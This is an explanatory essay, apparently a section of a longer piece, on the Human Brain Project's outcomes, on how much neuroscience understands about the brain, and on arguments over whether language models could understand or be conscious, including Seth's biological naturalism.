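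The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023. The European Union had promised it €1 billion, but it received €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. In their assessment for the Commission, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) describe the whole €607 million as EU funding. But the project's own *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* describes that total as "including partner contributions", so the lower EU figure is probably right.

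With this money, about 500 researchers produced more than 3,000 publications, a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions, and two kinds of brain-inspired computer. They also built a model of part of the human hippocampus with about 5 million neurons, or one for every 17,000 in a brain, but they did not simulate a whole human brain. A clinical trial recruited 356 people with epilepsy at 11 French hospitals to test whether a model of each patient's brain could help surgeons find where seizures start. The project's data and software are still available on a platform called EBRAINS, which received another €38 million for 2024 to 2026.

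The verdicts depend on which goals people are judging. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* rightly calls the Commission's assessment strongly positive. Yet Pipa and colleagues also write that the human brain is "still not fully understood", and that work on linking its smallest parts to behaviour is at an early stage. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." The researchers largely met the goals they adopted after 2015, but Markram's forecast failed.

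Markram's 2013 plan was arguably never really tested, because he lost control of the project and it got about 60% of the money. But when he made his 2009 forecast, he didn't mention needing either control or full funding. More money would have bought faster computers, but the model also needed a lot of data that no instrument could collect.

Forecasts have since become more careful. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported that scientists now see human brain emulation as "a matter of when, not if", though probably a few decades away. It expects emulations of a whole fruit fly or young zebrafish between 2029 and 2034. Checking that forecast will require agreeing in advance on what counts as an emulation, because Eon Systems had already announced an "uploaded" fly two months before the report. An emulation also would not necessarily explain how the brain works. Despite its headline, *The brain,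 solved*, Gawrylewski's introduction to a September 2026 special issue of Scientific American, says that the mind will keep generations of scientists occupied.

### Is almost nothing known?

Many neuroscientists say that we do not yet understand the brain. Fairhall (2021), in *In Silico*, writes that "everyone agrees that we do not yet understand how brains work". In *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity"*, Ed Lein says the field is "incredibly far" from a deep understanding of the human brain. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, a 2024 review, puts us "in the stone age".

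Most of these statements are narrower than they sound. Fairhall means that neuroscientists can't explain basic functions such as memory well enough, or design effective ways to restore mental health. The "stone age" remark is about how the brain's electricity relates to the mind, and it ends a long account of what researchers have learned about that electricity since the eighteenth century.

In *So, do we understand the brain yet?*, Finkel quotes Doris Tsao of the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that what we know about the brain, including her own work, "is trivial". Tsao had identified which face a monkey was looking at from the activity of 205 neurons. She also told Finkel that whatever you already understand is trivial and boring, and that everything researchers understand really well is still feed-forward, with neurons detecting more and more complex features. She does not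 deny that these principles are known, but she finds them uninteresting.

Karel Svoboda of the Allen Institute used the phrase "parlour tricks" for work that reads people's brain activity, for example to tell which film they are watching. The programs used for this learn which patterns of activity go with which film, and they can do this without an explanation of how the circuit works. Svoboda's laboratory has tried to explain the circuit for short-term memory. Mice learned to lick to the right for water after a high tone and to the left after a low one. Just before a lick, about 50 of the roughly 500 neurons under the microscope fired together for a few seconds. When Kayvon Daie stimulated those neurons with light, the mice licked to the right. This is evidence that the activity helps to hold the memory, and Daie is testing attractor models of how the activity lasts.

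A fly's direction of travel can differ from its heading. If it faces north while drifting east, for example, it travels north-east. In 2021, building on research into the fly's compass, Cheng Lyu, Larry Abbott and Gaby Maimon showed that neurons in the fly's brain calculate the direction of travel by adding four vectors, two pointing diagonally forwards and two diagonally backwards. The length of each is set by how fast the scene moves past the fly's eyes. Abbott, who trained as a physicist, told Finkel that researchers can now test theories in flies with the precision he was used to in physics.

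These cases, together with what is known about the spike, the calcium channels of dendrites and much of dopamine's role in learning, refute the claim that nothing is known. Some medical knowledge is also secure. Emily Murphy, a law professor interviewed by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, points out that doctors know which brain stem functions a person needs to stay alive, and can define death by the irreversible loss of those functions.

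The neuroscientist Per Roland, of the University of Copenhagen, makes the best case that neuroscience is missing something central. In *How far neuroscience is from understanding brains* (2023), he accepts that researchers understand the biology of brain cells relatively well, but says they lack a theory, meaning a general explanation, based on experiments, of how the parts interact at every scale from molecules to the whole brain. He blames the field's concepts more than a shortage of data.

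One of Roland's examples is that detailed models of the cortex become inactive when their input stops, whereas a real brain stays active even in sleep. Small recurrent models, such as those of the compass, do stay active without input, but they hold one simple state, and he is asking for models that produce the constantly changing activity of a mammal's brain.

He also argues that brains are largely autonomous. By his figures, only 5 to 15% of the spikes in the first visual and auditory areas of the cortex carry information about the surroundings, and he concludes that the rest must come from the brain's own activity. That conclusion is hasty, because spikes that carry little information about the surroundings can still depend on what the animal is doing. Carsen Stringer and colleagues found in 2019 that much of the apparently spontaneous activity in a mouse's visual cortex follows its running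 and facial movements. The weak relation between spikes and stimuli may also partly reflect poor models, which have improved since the studies he cites.

Megha Sehgal of the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre that we barely understand how a single neuron computes. She was referring to what happens in the dendritic branches and how it affects behaviour, which Roland also lists as an open problem, so she contradicts Roland less than she seems to. Jeff Lichtman of Harvard, who maps brains, doubts that anyone will ever be able to say they understand the brain. In Nautilus' *Neuroscience's Existential Crisis* (2021), he compares it to claiming to understand New York City. A person can know the subway map, the price of a flat in Queens and how the city gets its water, and would find it odd to be asked for a yes or no on whether they understand the city.

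### "Only matrix multiplication"

People also use these claims to argue about machines. A common argument is that a language model is only matrix multiplication, so it can't understand anything or be conscious. A common reply is that a brain is only matrix multiplication too.

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying a layer's activity by its matrix of weights gives all the weighted sums for the next layer at once. Language models do a lot of this, but if they did nothing else, a hundred layers could do no more than one. Multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6, and matrices combine in the same way. The function f, which each unit applies to its total, prevents the layers from combining into one. The correction doesn't weaken the argument much, because its defender can say "only simple arithmetic" instead.

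The argument also depends on the premise that nothing that only does simple arithmetic can have a mind. The reply "So is a brain" is meant as a counterexample. The composition reading is too weak to supply one, because brains contain much besides weighted connections, and the mind might depend on the rest. The reply therefore requires the sufficiency reading, and the weights and sums must account for a person's experience as well as their behavior. The evidence from dendrites, delays and neuropeptides counts against that reading, so the reply is weaker than it sounds.

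A better reply, which doesn't mention weights, is that no ion channel understands English, yet people, who are made of such parts, do. Having simple parts therefore doesn't show that the whole lacks understanding. This answers the objection's use of "only", but it gives no reason to think that a language model understands.

The argument that a language model has no mind because it is "only matrix multiplication" is also incomplete. Neuropeptides show that a brain is more than a network of point neurons, but the argument also needs evidence that a mind requires neuropeptides or something else the model lacks. Some people instead apply a version of the understanding reading to the machine, arguing that engineers know every operation in the model, so they know how it works and can see that there is no understanding in it. But knowing every operation is not enough to understand how a system works,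 as the microprocessor study showed for a much simpler device.

Without a theory of the brain, it is easy to test whether a model can translate a sentence but harder to test whether it is conscious. Kalvapalle (2025), in *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*, describes a debate between Hinton and his former protégé Nick Frosst, who co-founded the AI company Cohere. Hinton thought language models were "quite close" to humans in consciousness, and Frosst thought they were "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree". Both men know very well how language models work, so they are unlikely to be disagreeing about that.

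### Whether a mind has to be alive

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, has given the fullest argument that consciousness depends on our being living organisms, a view he calls biological naturalism. He made the academic case in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* in 2025 and published a popular version, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, in January 2026.

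Seth starts from the separation of software and hardware in computers. You can move a program to another computer because it doesn't depend on the machine it runs on, but a neuron's activity changes the neuron, which also constantly rebuilds itself. Bownds (2026) summarises Seth as arguing that a silicon chip could not replace a neuron, because what a neuron does is bound up with its metabolism and waste clearance. Seth also thinks that the brain's basic job is to keep the body alive, and that feelings such as hunger and mood come from that job. A language model has no body to keep alive. He concludes that conscious machines are unlikely on the current path, though he doesn't rule them out, and that they become more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

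Computational functionalists hold that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. In the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, one participant gives the example of an emulated Atari console, on which you can really play the game Adventure. Like the simulated adding machine, which really adds, this example supports functionalism only if consciousness is a computation. Another participant leans towards that view but admits to having seen no compelling argument for it.

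In the 1990s, David Chalmers proposed a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour would never change, and Chalmers thought it implausible that their experience could fade without their noticing or mentioning it.

Seth's point about metabolism is an objection to the chips in the thought experiment. To behave exactly like a neuron, a chip would have to send spikes, release neuropeptides, respond to the adenosine around it and change with use. A functionalist can add these functions to the chip's specification, and Seth can answer that a device which did everything a neuron does would practically be a living cell. They would then disagree about very few possible machines. Their disagreement about present-day computers would depend on which of these functions matter for consciousness,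 which the thought experiment can't establish.

Other critics question the line between living and non-living things. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems, so an artificial system could have them. In *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, Gardels contrasts Seth with Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google, who regard life as a kind of computation. If life is a kind of computation, showing that consciousness requires life would not show that it requires more than computation.

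Our limited knowledge of the brain doesn't settle whether an AI system could have a mind. Sceptics sometimes say that nobody could have built a mind because nobody knows how the brain makes one, but people often build things before they can explain them. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists worked out the theory of heat, and training finds a network's weights without anyone knowing what the weights should be. Others say that a language model might be conscious because we don't know how the brain produces consciousness. The same reasoning would apply to a thermostat, so it gives no evidence about language models in particular.

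Knowing more about circuits would not be enough either. Researchers know what the fly's compass computes and which cells do it, but this doesn't tell them whether the fly feels anything. To find out, they would need to know which features of a brain consciousness depends on, and some findings bear on that. The cerebellum contains about four fifths of the human brain's neurons, and its synapses vary in strength like those elsewhere, yet people born without one are conscious. A very large number of living cells with adjustable connections is therefore not enough for consciousness. The cortex has many more loops of excitatory neurons driving each other than the cerebellum does, and some theories hold that consciousness depends on such loops. If experiments supported these theories, engineers could check whether a machine has similar loops, but Seth and a functionalist would still disagree about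 whether loops in silicon could support consciousness.
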